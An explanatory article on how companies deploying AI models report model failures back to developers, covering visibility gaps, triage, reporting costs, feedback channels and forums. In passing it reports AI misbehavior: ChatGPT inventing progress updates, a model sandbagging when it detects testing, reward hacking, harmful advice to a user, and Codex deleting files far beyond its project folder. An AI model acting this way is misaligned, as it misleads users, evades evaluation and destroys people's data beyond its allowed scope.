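# How companies that deploy AI models report model behavior back to developers, and what those reports miss

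## Who builds the model, who deploys it, and what each can see

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text until it can answer questions, write code and operate other software. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable models, and thousands of others pay to use them. These deployers send text to a model through an API, a software interface billed by use, and build its replies into their own products. They then see how the model behaves in settings its developer never examined, such as a hospital's scheduling system or an airline's help desk. When the model misbehaves there, the people who notice usually can't retrain it, and the developer often doesn't know about the problem. Reports from deployers are one way for the developer to find out.

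### One product, four parties

Suppose an airline uses Anthropic's model, Claude, to run a chat agent on its website that can answer questions, change bookings and issue refunds. Anthropic is the *developer*, or lab, and the airline is the *deployer*. A passenger who types into the chat window is the *end user*, and may not know that the agent runs on Claude. The airline can buy access to Claude directly from Anthropic, but there is often a fourth party, a *hosting platform*, which is a cloud service that sells access to the model, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry.

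Anthropic and OpenAI use other words for the deployer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants the model to behave, calls the deployer an "operator". OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), uses "developer", which can be confusing because OpenAI is itself a developer in the more usual sense.

Askell and colleagues compare the arrangement to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency, where the agency's rules of conduct outrank the owner's. They use the comparison to explain authority, but it also fits what each party knows. The owner sees the worker on the job, while the agency knows how it trained the worker and has other clients to compare with. Unlike a human worker, though, the same model works for thousands of clients at once. This matters for reporting because a bad habit that one client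 notices is probably appearing at others too.

### What each party can see

The airline wrote the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before a passenger's first message. Askell and colleagues give an example of such an instruction: "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." A passenger who asks about a storm and gets no answer will think the agent is broken. The airline knows the refusal is deliberate, because it doesn't want the chatbot to seem to give authoritative advice on delays. It also knows which tools it connected, who its customers are, and what happened afterwards, including whether a refund went out and to whom.

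A deployer's view has gaps. Deployers often don't watch conversations as they happen, and some run automated pipelines with no person involved. A deployer that rents a model from OpenAI may also not see everything that went into a reply. Some of OpenAI's models write out a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before they answer. OpenAI shows deployers at most a summary of it, partly for competitive reasons and partly because it may contain material that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI may also insert its own system messages, which the deployer may not know about.

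End users see the least of the system, only their own messages, the replies, and sometimes a tool's output. But a passenger using an airline's assistant knows what she wanted, and may be the first to find out that she didn't get it. If she complains, she'll complain to the airline, and Anthropic, the model's developer, hears about it only if the airline passes it on.

A hosting platform further limits what the developer sees. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon Bedrock does not share customers' content with model providers today, even for accounts with an old setting that would permit it. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to a few recent Claude models, so AWS keeps their prompts and replies for up to 30 days and may review them itself, but Anthropic does not receive them. If the airline uses Bedrock and wants Anthropic's staff to read a troubling conversation,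 the airline has to send it to them.

The developer has a broad view. It knows how it trained the model and what changed between versions, and it can compare customers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) illustrates how far this view extends. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests by the model to run a piece of software) from its public API, which covers thousands of customers. It could not reliably link requests into sessions, so it had to judge each action alone. It could see Claude order a financial trade, for instance, but not whether the trade went through. It suspected that many apparent data thefts were security tests, and it could not see whether a person later checked the agent's work. It also dropped any group of actions that too few customers shared, so it would have missed unusual behavior that occurred with only one or two deployers.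 Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own programming product, but this covers only one product with one main use.

Suppose an airline's AI agent, built on an Anthropic model, grants a refund that the airline's policy forbids. The airline can see the loss, but can't easily tell whether its prompt was ambiguous, whether a new model version behaves differently, or whether other companies have the same problem. Anthropic is better placed to answer the last two questions, but it doesn't know that anything went wrong.

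### Reports, flaws, incidents and triage

A *report* is a message deliberately sent to the developer describing how a model behaved. A log file is not a report, and neither is an angry post that nobody forwards to the developer.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, distinguishes flaws from incidents. A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviors that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not the policy is written down. An *incident* is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. If the airline's agent will refund anyone who claims to work for the airline, it has a flaw from the day it goes live, and the first incident happens when a passenger tries this and gets the money. Safety engineers tend to call conditions that may lead to an incident a "hazard", while security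 specialists tend to call them a "vulnerability". The definition of a flaw is deliberately broad, so when a policy is only implied, two deployers can see the same behavior and disagree about whether there is anything to report.

*Triage* is the sorting of incoming reports by kind, severity and credibility to decide who looks at them and when. It depends on mundane details. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location. The name "Claude" isn't enough because it covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, an API or someone else's product. Most of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box. The airline's engineers can look up the version in their own code, but the passenger can't.

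### Four kinds of complaint

Deployers complain about four different things, and their software can tell only some of them apart.

Service faults, where the API is down or overloaded and the request fails, are easy to count with ordinary monitoring tools. Anthropic's *HTTP errors* lists the codes the API returns: 429 when a customer exceeds its rate limit, 500 for an internal error, and 529 when traffic is too heavy. But an error can also occur partway through a streamed answer, after the API has already sent the code for success.

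Unwanted refusals are harder to count. Here the model, or a filter around it, declines something that the deployer considers reasonable. Askell and colleagues list varieties that Anthropic doesn't want either, such as refusing over harms that are possible but very unlikely, or mistaking a request for a harmful one because of its surface features. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three technical forms:

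- A validation check rejects the input and returns an error code.
- A safety classifier, an automatic filter, cuts off the reply. The API returns the code for success, with a "refusal" label and usually a policy category.
- The model itself declines, in ordinary prose, with no label.

A deployer that watches only error rates will catch the first form and miss the other two. It will certainly miss cases where the model does a watered-down version of the task without telling the user, another item on Askell and colleagues' list.

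That leaves lack of ability and *misalignment*. Lack of ability means that the model attempts the right task and gets it wrong. Misalignment means that its behavior departs from what its developer or user intended, for reasons other than a fault or a lack of ability. OpenAI draws a similar line between execution errors, such as a wrong medication dose, and misaligned goals, as when a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. The two look the same to the deployer's software because both arrive as completed answers, usually with the label that Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives to any reply that ended naturally. To tell them apart, somebody has to read the reply and often has to know what happened next.

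A single conversation can show both a limit of ability and misalignment. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes cases that OpenAI found in ChatGPT traffic. In one, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, gave delivery times, and kept the user waiting for hours before admitting that it couldn't do the work. Being unable to work in the background is a limit of ability, but inventing progress updates is misalignment. A hurried engineer could easily report the whole conversation as "doesn't work".

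The developer's and the user's intentions can also conflict. When another user asked for help making a girl cry, ChatGPT suggested increasingly harsh tactics, although OpenAI instructs the model to avoid negativity toward individuals. Users who get the help they want have little reason to complain.

Some apparent model failures are caused by the deployer's code. Anthropic warns that Claude may return an empty reply when a deployer's code adds text immediately after a tool's results, because that pattern leads the model to end its turn. To an airline whose code does this, the model appears to have gone silent, but the airline has to change its own code to fix the problem.

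### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test their models before release, so why would they need anyone's reports?

One reason is arithmetic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If query *i* has probability *pᵢ* of producing some bad behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once is

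1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of showing a behavior on each query, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of showing it even once. A billion queries will produce it about a thousand times.

Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They measure how likely each test query is to produce the behavior, even when it usually doesn't, and extrapolate from the riskiest ones. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their estimate of the worst query's risk was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse forecasts. But someone has to name the behavior first, and the method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones real users will send.

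*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the usual tests at OpenAI and other companies predict real behavior badly: they cover too few uses, they rely on prompts chosen for being difficult, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested and act differently. The researchers instead took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Among misbehaviors whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, this method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts on the same categories.

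Testing is getting better, but mostly on traffic OpenAI can already see. For their main forecasts, Williams and colleagues left out all API and enterprise traffic, which is where deployers' traffic is found, along with conversations that had files attached. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting a shortcut in how training scores the model). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and got 35.2, a 21-fold error. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including tools whose state they couldn't reproduce. Simulating the tools helped in some of their experiments, so this gap may narrow. For now, a deployer's product is largely made of such tools, like the airline's booking system, which OpenAI doesn't have in its lab.

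Sheahan writes that however extensive the testing, "unknown unknowns", the failures nobody thought to look for, appear only once models are exposed to the full range of real use. In one of her cases, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, in wording that could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and supplied code with no confirmation step or backup, and the user lost the data when the code ran. OpenAI could not have known from the reply that the assumption was wrong. It found out because the user came back to the same chat and said so. A passenger with a cancelled booking is more likely to call the airline, which then holds the only evidence.

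### From occurrence to changed model

A single occurrence has to get through several steps before it can change a model, and it can drop out at any of them.

1. The model misbehaves in the deployer's product.
2. Someone notices, and traces the trouble to the model instead of to the deployer's own prompt or code.
3. The deployer decides that telling the developer is worth the effort.
4. The report goes in through some channel: a feedback button, a support desk, a public forum, a bounty program that pays for flaws, an early-access arrangement or a legal notice. The developer may also come across the behavior in its own usage logs, where its contracts let it look.
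5. The developer's staff triage the report, try to reproduce the behavior and look for the cause.
6. They weigh it against the other reports they have, which are a skewed sample of what actually happened.
7. The developer retrains the model, adjusts a filter, rewrites its documentation, or does nothing.

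## How a deployer notices a problem and decides whether to report it

Everything up to the decision to report happens inside the deployer's company. It takes time that the airline's engineers also need for running the booking service.

### Noticing

An agent can make a small error in a polite, clear answer. For example, a passenger asks how late she can change her ticket for free, and the agent tells her 24 hours before departure, but the rule for her fare is 48 hours.

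The airline's application logs record each request, how long it took, which tools the model called and whether anything returned an error. They reveal crashes, slow replies, malformed output and an agent calling the same tool over and over, but in this case they show a quick, successful reply. Programming is unusual because software can often check the answer by compiling the code and running its tests. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the people behind 86 agents in live or pilot use, and found that most agents have no such fast check. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approvals, learned of mistakes only later, from financial losses or delays for patients.

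Customer complaints don't help much here either. The passenger believes the answer, so she has no reason to complain and may well click the thumbs-up. If she tries to change her flight 30 hours before departure and has to pay, she'll complain about the fee, perhaps to an airport clerk who never learns that a chatbot was involved.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly ones they rent through an API. Seventeen collected feedback from users, but several doubted that thumbs up or down told them much. One, who worked on legal research, pointed out that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of many possible failures occurred. Another, who worked on a voice assistant for cars, had watched test users react with delight to replies that the engineers in the room considered bugs.

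The airline's own tests catch wrong answers only to questions that somebody thought to include. They are most useful for catching answers that become wrong after a change. But 15 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers, and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring, and trials of two versions on live users. Some of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees tested only ordinary cases where everything goes smoothly, and one said that some teams launch without evaluating at all.

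A few teams use a second model as a judge, for instance to check that each answer agrees with the documents the system looked up. If the airline's system had looked up the rules for a more flexible fare, the 24-hour answer would pass this check because it matches those rules. Some teams have the judge score its confidence in each answer, then send low-scoring answers to human experts and spot-check the rest. A fluent false statement will probably score high, so a person may never review it.

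Deployers still rely mainly on people to catch errors. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 74% of those who answered the question relied on human checking. An employee who knows the fare rules would catch the error at once, but only if she read that conversation.

### Tracing the fault to the model

Once an employee has caught the wrong deadline, the airline still has to find out where it came from. There are at least six candidates:

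- The system prompt contains an old sentence about flexible fares.
- The retrieval system, which looks up documents for the model to read, fetched the wrong page.
- The booking tool returned the wrong type of fare.
- The airline's code switched to a different API, which passes text to the model in another form.
- The hosting platform changed how it runs the model.
- The model, perhaps in a new version, had the right page and misread it, or made the rule up.

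Only the last cause is clearly a matter for Anthropic, and the passenger's conversation looks the same in every case. Seventeen of van der Maden and colleagues' 19 interviewees had trouble turning test results into fixes, largely because they couldn't isolate the cause. "Which dials do I change?" one of them asked. Another described failures that came from a combination of six components, so the team had to build a separate set of tests to find the root cause. Even if each of six components has only two possible settings, there are 64 combinations to try.

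The airline can hold its own prompt and documents fixed while it investigates, but it can't hold the provider's side fixed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often that side moves. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model). They recorded the log probabilities that each model assigned to the likeliest first tokens, or word fragments, of its reply. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over 24 hourly samples and compared each window with the next:

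S = (1/*n*) Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|,

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two windows and *n* is the number of tokens. They flagged a change only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

Tests found 37 suspected changes in model endpoints at seven of ten providers. When asked about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. The results were better for deployers that buy directly from a large developer. None of OpenAI's own 19 endpoints showed a change, although GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure did. Of the 37 cases, 34 involved models whose weights anyone can download. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

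The same model can also behave differently at different providers because of how they run it, according to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026). Some resellers may not be serving the model they name. An audit of eleven reseller platforms in *KBF* (2026) flagged 12 of 42 endpoints as inconsistent with the advertised model, including seven of the ten that offered Claude Opus 4.6. These flags are statistical inferences, but a deployer on one of those platforms could complain to Anthropic about a model that Anthropic didn't make.

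### One model, two APIs

OpenAI offers most of its models through two interfaces, the older Chat Completions API and the newer Responses API. *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* reports that a group of AI safety researchers expected a model to behave the same through both, but found that its behavior differed.

One team fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further on their own examples, to write ungrammatically. The training worked, but it seemed to have failed when they tried the model in OpenAI's playground, a web page for testing models, because its grammar there was mostly fine. The playground had switched to the Responses API by default, and the model made grammatical errors in only 10% of its answers through that API, compared with almost 90% through the Chat Completions API.

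Chance doesn't explain the difference. Another of their models, trained to take risks, answered certain prompts differently through the two APIs every time, even with the randomness setting at zero. The researchers' best guess was that the APIs wrap a user's text in different hidden markers. A model that had seen only the old markers in fine-tuning might have learned to show its new behavior only when they were present.

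The ungrammatical model was the most extreme case they found, and they suspected that only fine-tuned models were affected. A commenter then described a prompt for which the ordinary GPT-4o mini returned only a rejection label through the Responses API, but gave detailed reasoning and the label through Chat Completions. That is one person's observation, but it suggests that the problem may not be limited to fine-tuned models.

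Part of the difference between the two APIs is intentional. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* tells deployers that its reasoning models perform better through Responses, and reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, with the same prompt and setup. The software blogger Sean Goedecke explains that this is because OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning secret, so the older API can't carry that reasoning from one turn of a conversation to the next.

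An airline that moves its agent from one OpenAI API to the other may see the agent behave differently and blame the model, even though the model hasn't changed. If the airline reports the problem without saying which API it uses, an OpenAI engineer may test the other one and find nothing wrong.

### Making it happen again

*Inconsistent Fine-Tune Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows how much work it can take to isolate a fault. One user had fine-tuned GPT-4o for a product they were building to interpret images. The model behaved as trained through the Chat Completions API but acted like ordinary GPT-4o through the Responses API. Another user tried to reproduce this with a text-only fine-tuned model and, after some delays, got the trained behavior through both APIs.

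The builder contacted OpenAI and passed on its reply that Responses didn't support fine-tuned models at all. The other user had just run several of them through Responses, and suspected that a bot had made up the answer. After more tests, the builder concluded that the fault appeared only when the input included an image. The other user then trained a new model on images and confirmed this, finding that the trained behavior vanished when the request included an image.

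Two people and a model trained for the purpose were needed to establish what was wrong, and support gave a misleading answer along the way. The builder could have avoided the problem from the start by continuing to use Chat Completions, and a busier person might have done that without reporting it.

Randomness makes this harder. Models usually choose their words partly by chance. Chauvin and colleagues explain that results would vary even without this, because providers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch can slightly change a result. If the airline's agent gives the wrong deadline on one attempt in 50, an engineer who tries 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing the error. She needs about 150 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

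If the agent uses tools, the person investigating must also restore the booking, the fare rules as they stood that day, and the results of each tool call. She can't reissue a real refund 150 times, so she needs a copy of the booking system to experiment on. If she replaces the passenger's details with invented ones for privacy, the agent may no longer behave the same way.

### What a report costs and what it brings

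Suppose that the engineer gets this far and is sure that the model is at fault. What does the airline gain by telling Anthropic?

An airline that reports a problem with Claude might get a fix that it couldn't make itself. It might also learn that its own code caused the problem, or get advice on what to do in the meantime. But the airline bears the whole burden of reporting, while a fix also benefits everyone else who uses Claude, including rival airlines that never reported anything.

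A simple inequality captures the choice. Let *q* be the chance that a report leads to a fix, *B* what the fix is worth to the deployer beyond any workaround it already has, and *C* the cost of reporting. The deployer gains by reporting if

*qB* > *C*.

In a hypothetical case where a report costs $1,000 in staff time and has a 5% chance of leading to a fix, the fix must be worth more than $20,000 to the deployer to justify reporting. A cheap workaround lowers the fix's value to the deployer and so makes a report less worthwhile, even if the flaw is serious for other deployers.

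The most ordinary obstacle to reporting is the staff time it takes. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees described how teams react when an evaluation finds problems late in development: "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." A team that won't spend time on a known fault in its own product is unlikely to spend time reporting it to OpenAI. It also may not know where to send the report. Longpre and colleagues found that many professional AI flaw researchers were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and an airline's engineers have less reason to know about them.

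*Confidentiality* matters because the best evidence is often a customer's own conversation. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data, and a team that handled medical records had a contract preventing its model provider from training on them. Such a clause doesn't necessarily forbid a bug report, but an engineer would be wise to ask a lawyer before sending a patient's record to the provider, which takes more time. Some participants at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) also feared another company's model would train on their data and leak it, and some said their organizations ran their own models for this reason.

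Liability may also deter the airline from reporting. A written report shows that the airline knew about the wrong deadlines on a certain date. If the agent keeps giving them, a passenger's lawyer could use the report as evidence. Staying silent also carries legal risks, especially if the airline's internal messages show that it knew anyway.

*Rivalry* can discourage a report when the developer also sells products to the deployer's customers. Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude among its models, competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. If Cursor's makers reported in detail where Claude fails their users, Anthropic would learn what those users are trying to do, and the resulting fix would improve Claude Code. But it would also improve Cursor, whose makers can't fix Claude themselves. It's hard to know how often liability or rivalry stops a report, because a company that keeps quiet for either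 reason is unlikely to tell an interviewer.

### Leaving, complaining and patching the prompt

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways customers respond when a product gets worse. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain in the hope of improving it, which he called *voice*. Exit usually takes the customer little effort, but the seller learns little from it except that something is wrong. Complaining takes more time and effort but gives the seller reasons. When leaving is easy, a complaint has more force because the seller could lose the customer, but customers are also less likely to complain.

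Some deployers can easily leave a supplier. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 59% of the agents for which they had an answer used more than one model, so their builders may be able to move a troublesome task to another supplier. Anthropic would see the customer's usage fall but wouldn't know whether the cause was price, speed or a model that invented fare rules. Hirschman also noticed that the customers who care most about quality may leave first, and these are the deployers most likely to have described the fault well.

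Other deployers can't easily switch models. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests become fitted to one model's behavior, so switching even to a newer model can break a working product. One team kept an old model running alongside its replacement for this reason. By Hirschman's reasoning, customers who can't easily leave can be expected to complain more.

Deployers can often fix a problem themselves by changing the prompt. The airline adds a line, "Never state a deadline for changes; link to the fare rules instead," and the wrong answers stop. The airline keeps using Claude and doesn't report the problem, so this is neither exit nor voice. Its traffic no longer shows the flaw, so it looks to Anthropic like a satisfied customer, and the next airline to deploy Claude runs into the same flaw.

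Changing the prompt is often the right thing to do. Sometimes the prompt was the problem, and even when it wasn't, passengers shouldn't have to wait for a new model. It's also the main control most deployers have. Fourteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used models without any fine-tuning. But a patch can stay in the prompt after everyone has forgotten what it was for. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) uses the term "prompt debt" for prompts that have no owner or tests and are full of phrases whose purpose nobody remembers. An engineer who finds the line about deadlines two years later can't tell whether it works around a flaw in the model or reflects a former manager's taste.

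Aljohani and Do (2025) offer limited evidence of how common this is. In *PromptDebt*, they searched public code from January 2024 for comments in which programmers admitted to unfinished or makeshift work. In a sample of 998 such comments, 66 concerned prompts, the largest category specific to language models. The code is now almost three years old, and the count covers only what programmers wrote down. It doesn't show how many prompt changes cover up a model's flaw, and the engineer who added the airline's line about deadlines may well have thought it needed no comment.

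### Large customers

This suggests that developers hear little from the companies that use their models, but a few very large customers might make up for many that don't report. A bank that runs millions of conversations a month through Claude gains far more from a fix than a small airline does, while reporting takes about the same effort, so *B* grows and *C* hardly changes. The bank may also have an account manager at Anthropic, so it doesn't have to search for the right form, and Anthropic has good reason to listen to a customer whose departure it would notice, so *q* rises too. Such a customer can also afford experts to check the model's answers and engineers to reproduce faults properly, so one of its reports could be worth more to Anthropic than a hundred vague complaints.

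The argument is plausible, but size doesn't guarantee that the early steps go well. The interviewee who described teams pushing products live with known problems worked at a company with more than 500 employees. Another interviewee at a company that large asked colleagues whether they would withdraw their product if it scored badly on keeping to its source documents, and got no answer. Van der Maden and colleagues also cite an earlier study of teams at Microsoft, which has as much expertise and money as any deployer. Only 36.3% of those teams had proper ways of evaluating the language models in their products. And a bank that buys Claude through a cloud service may have its account manager at the cloud company instead of at Anthropic, so even a careful report would have to go through another company first.

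## Feedback buttons, support desks, forums and issue trackers

An airline engineer who has traced a wrong fare deadline to Claude and decided to report it has to find somewhere to send the report. Developers offer several channels that anyone can use without a contract, but that pay no reward. Most were designed for people who use the developers' own chat and coding products, and none quite suits an airline that calls a model from its own code.

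### Rating buttons and a form

The thumbs-down button is the easiest way to report a reply. A ChatGPT user who taps it can choose "Safety or Legal concern" from a list and add details. OpenAI gives similar instructions for reporting shared conversations, ads and GPTs (customized versions of ChatGPT), but none for reporting a reply that came through the API. If an airline used the API to build its own chatbot, a thumbs-down button in that chat window would notify only the airline.

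Businesses can also buy Claude as a chat product for their staff, and feedback sent through the button in that product does go to Anthropic. When a user submits feedback, Anthropic stores the whole conversation and the model settings for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* The stored data excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copied it into the chat. Anthropic may use the conversation for research or to train its models. By default it doesn't train on business or API customers' data, so a deliberate report is one of the few ways a troublesome conversation from one of these customers can end up in training.

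The airline's engineer could also use the feedback button in Anthropic's Workbench, a web page for trying out prompts. She could paste in the system prompt and the passenger's question, then rate the wrong answer. Anthropic would receive only what she had pasted, without the booking system behind it. Anthropic also removes the link to the customer's identity before using any feedback, which protects the airline but presumably makes it hard for a researcher puzzled by the fare rules to ask about them. The airline's administrators may also have turned the button off for the whole organization, which Anthropic allows.

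OpenAI has a public form for "examples where our models did not meet your expectations". The submissions help its research team improve the models, and anyone who fills in the form agrees that OpenAI may use the data for training and evaluation. An airline that submits a passenger's conversation therefore gives OpenAI permission to train on it, which the airline's own privacy policy may not allow. The form's introduction doesn't mention any reply to the submitter.

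### The support desk

In *Just trying to help report errors*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a new API user called Toddd described how hard it can be to find the right place to report an error. Toddd's third request to OpenAI's image model, gpt-image-2, returned a message that the safety system had rejected it. The message included instructions for anyone who thought this was a mistake to go to OpenAI's help site and quote the request ID. Toddd thought it was a mistake and wanted to help OpenAI improve a new product, but found no form on the site and no link to one.

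Another user replied first, saying that there was no form and that the usual way was to open the support chat in the corner of the help site and provide the request ID, the exact prompt, the name of the model, and the reason for thinking the filter was wrong. An OpenAI employee, signing as Mark G., confirmed this and added that emailing the support desk would also work. Mark G. agreed that the error message was confusing and said that staff were forwarding the complaint.

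Nobody in the thread discussed the image. OpenAI got a useful report about its error message, but Toddd had wanted to flag a fault in the filter and had learned only where to start reporting it.

The four items on the list make a decent report. Staff can use the request ID to look for the exact request, as long as OpenAI still has it. Some customers have *zero data retention*, a contract setting under which the developer doesn't store their inputs and outputs after processing them, so these customers have to include the prompt in their message. The customer's reason for the request also matters, because the filter's record may not show why the request is legitimate, for example when a hospital wants an anatomical drawing.

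A chatbot may handle a support message before any person sees it. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a forum thread that began in March 2026, a user who had lost a great many files wrote that they had answered all of an AI support agent's questions by email, and asked to hear from a person. Another said that the support chat had stopped responding after about five exchanges. Both accounts come from very upset customers, and a chatbot can collect a request ID as well as a person can. But when nobody at OpenAI has seen a fault before, the customer needs someone who can tell that it's new.

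### Reporting to a router

Some deployers buy access through a router, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. One router, OpenRouter, has its own way to report a bad reply, which is easier than anything OpenAI offered Toddd. The customer clicks a flag next to the reply, picks a category and writes a comment, and OpenRouter's software automatically attaches the reply's ID.

The report goes to OpenRouter, though, which says its own team reviews the feedback to improve its choice of providers, error handling, billing and reliability. It doesn't mention passing reports to the company that trained the model. Reports are sorted into seven categories: latency, incoherence, incorrect response, formatting, billing, API error and other. A report that an agent knowingly broke the airline's refund policy would have to go under "incorrect response" or "other", next to ordinary factual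 mistakes. If OpenRouter responded by sending the airline's requests to a different provider of the same model, the airline might well see the same behavior again.

### Feedback commands in coding tools

Reports from coding tools contain much more evidence. A programmer who uses Claude Code can type `/feedback`, and the tool sends Anthropic a copy of the entire conversation, including the code. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps this copy for five years and may use it to improve its products. The programmer can also open a public issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track bugs.

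In an earlier version of *Data usage*, Anthropic promised not to train generative models on feedback from Claude Code. The current version omits that promise, and Anthropic's terms for business customers now allow training on coding sessions those customers report. A company whose lawyers approved the feedback command under the old terms should probably ask them to review it again.

Claude Code also sometimes shows users a short survey that asks, "How is Claude doing this session?" Answering sends Anthropic only a rating. Anthropic may then ask for permission to upload the transcript, which it keeps for up to six months and can't use for training. Users in organizations with zero data retention don't get this second request.

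For customers who run Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic turns the `/feedback` command off by default but leaves the survey on, so it may learn that a session on Bedrock went badly without finding out what happened.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a `/feedback` command. According to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, users decide which logs or diagnostics to send to the tool's maintainers. OpenAI improved the command in October 2025, after users had complained for weeks that Codex was getting worse. The company needed their help because neither its own use of Codex nor its main product metrics had shown an obvious problem, according to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team (Tibo, 2025). The new version had four categories (bug, good result, bad result and other) and a comment box, and engineers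 could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run the model. Engineers were soon triaging more than 100 issues a day.

Many users said that Codex had become slow. OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved, but when engineers looked at some of the reported sessions, they saw the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. Other users reported that Codex switched languages in the middle of a sentence. The engineers traced this to a bug in the software that constrains the model's output, and estimated that it had affected less than 0.25% of sessions, so few that an average over all sessions could easily hide the fault.

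The airline's refund agent has no such command. Its engineers could build one, but they would then have to decide what to do with the reports, and would end up sending them through the support chat.

### Forums and issue trackers

People who report a problem on a public forum write what they think is relevant and attach what seems safe to make public. Other users read the post, and sometimes the developer's staff do too. The answer often comes from a stranger, as it did for Toddd.

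Public issue trackers, which list software's known bugs, work in a similar way but are more orderly. Their big advantage over private tickets is that other users can protect themselves before the developer has fixed anything. For example, users found that Codex was writing so many log entries that it might wear out a computer's solid-state drive. The GitHub issue was still open when Windows Report published *OpenAI Codex CLI Bug May Wear Out SSDs With Excessive Logging*, but Linux and Mac users could already work around the bug by keeping the log in memory.

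This was a fault in the tool, not in the model's judgment. Trackers like this one belong to a particular tool, so they mix complaints about the model with complaints about the program around it.

Researchers have studied forum posts to find out what people who build on language models struggle with. *Voices from the Frontier* (2024) covers 29,576 topics on OpenAI's developer forum. The researchers selected 9,301 recently active topics about developers' concerns and read a sample of 886 to develop categories. *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers* (2024) classifies 2,364 posts from the same forum, excluding announcements, project showcases and other posts that weren't about building something. It also examines GitHub issues about a wider range of models. *Developer Challenges on Large Language Models* (2024) has the largest collection, with 26,474 posts from OpenAI's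 forum and 8,593 from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

The researchers in such studies sorted posts by what the programmer found difficult, so their categories can't be used to count model failures separately from problems with billing, setup and error codes. Someone who asks how to word a prompt so that the model stops inventing discounts has described a flaw in the model, but the post may well end up under "prompts". A complaint that the model ignores instructions may stem from a bug in the programmer's own code.

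A sample of this size is also likely to miss rare behavior. If one in a thousand of the 9,301 topics described an alarming new behavior, a random sample of 886 would have about a 40% chance of containing none of them. All three studies also date from 2024, when far fewer people let a model run commands on their computers.

Forums are a poor place for confidential evidence. In August 2026, a Codex user whose Windows computer had lost system files and programs posted *On August 12, 2026, between approximately 21:48 and 21:55, a recursive deletion*, which listed what OpenAI should look for in its records. The user offered logs, screenshots and a session ID, but asked for a private channel because they contained personal information. An airline's engineer would have the same problem if the evidence included a passenger's booking.

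### The deleted files

That August report was one of many. The March thread about Codex began when a user reported that the agent, which was supposed to work in one project folder, had deleted more than 370 gigabytes of files from all over the computer. The user had turned on Full Access mode, which lets Codex run commands without its usual restrictions. More than a dozen people added similar stories, including one who had lost 700 gigabytes. Another poster found three complaints from the autumn of 2025, two of them on GitHub, about Codex deleting or trying to delete things it shouldn't have.

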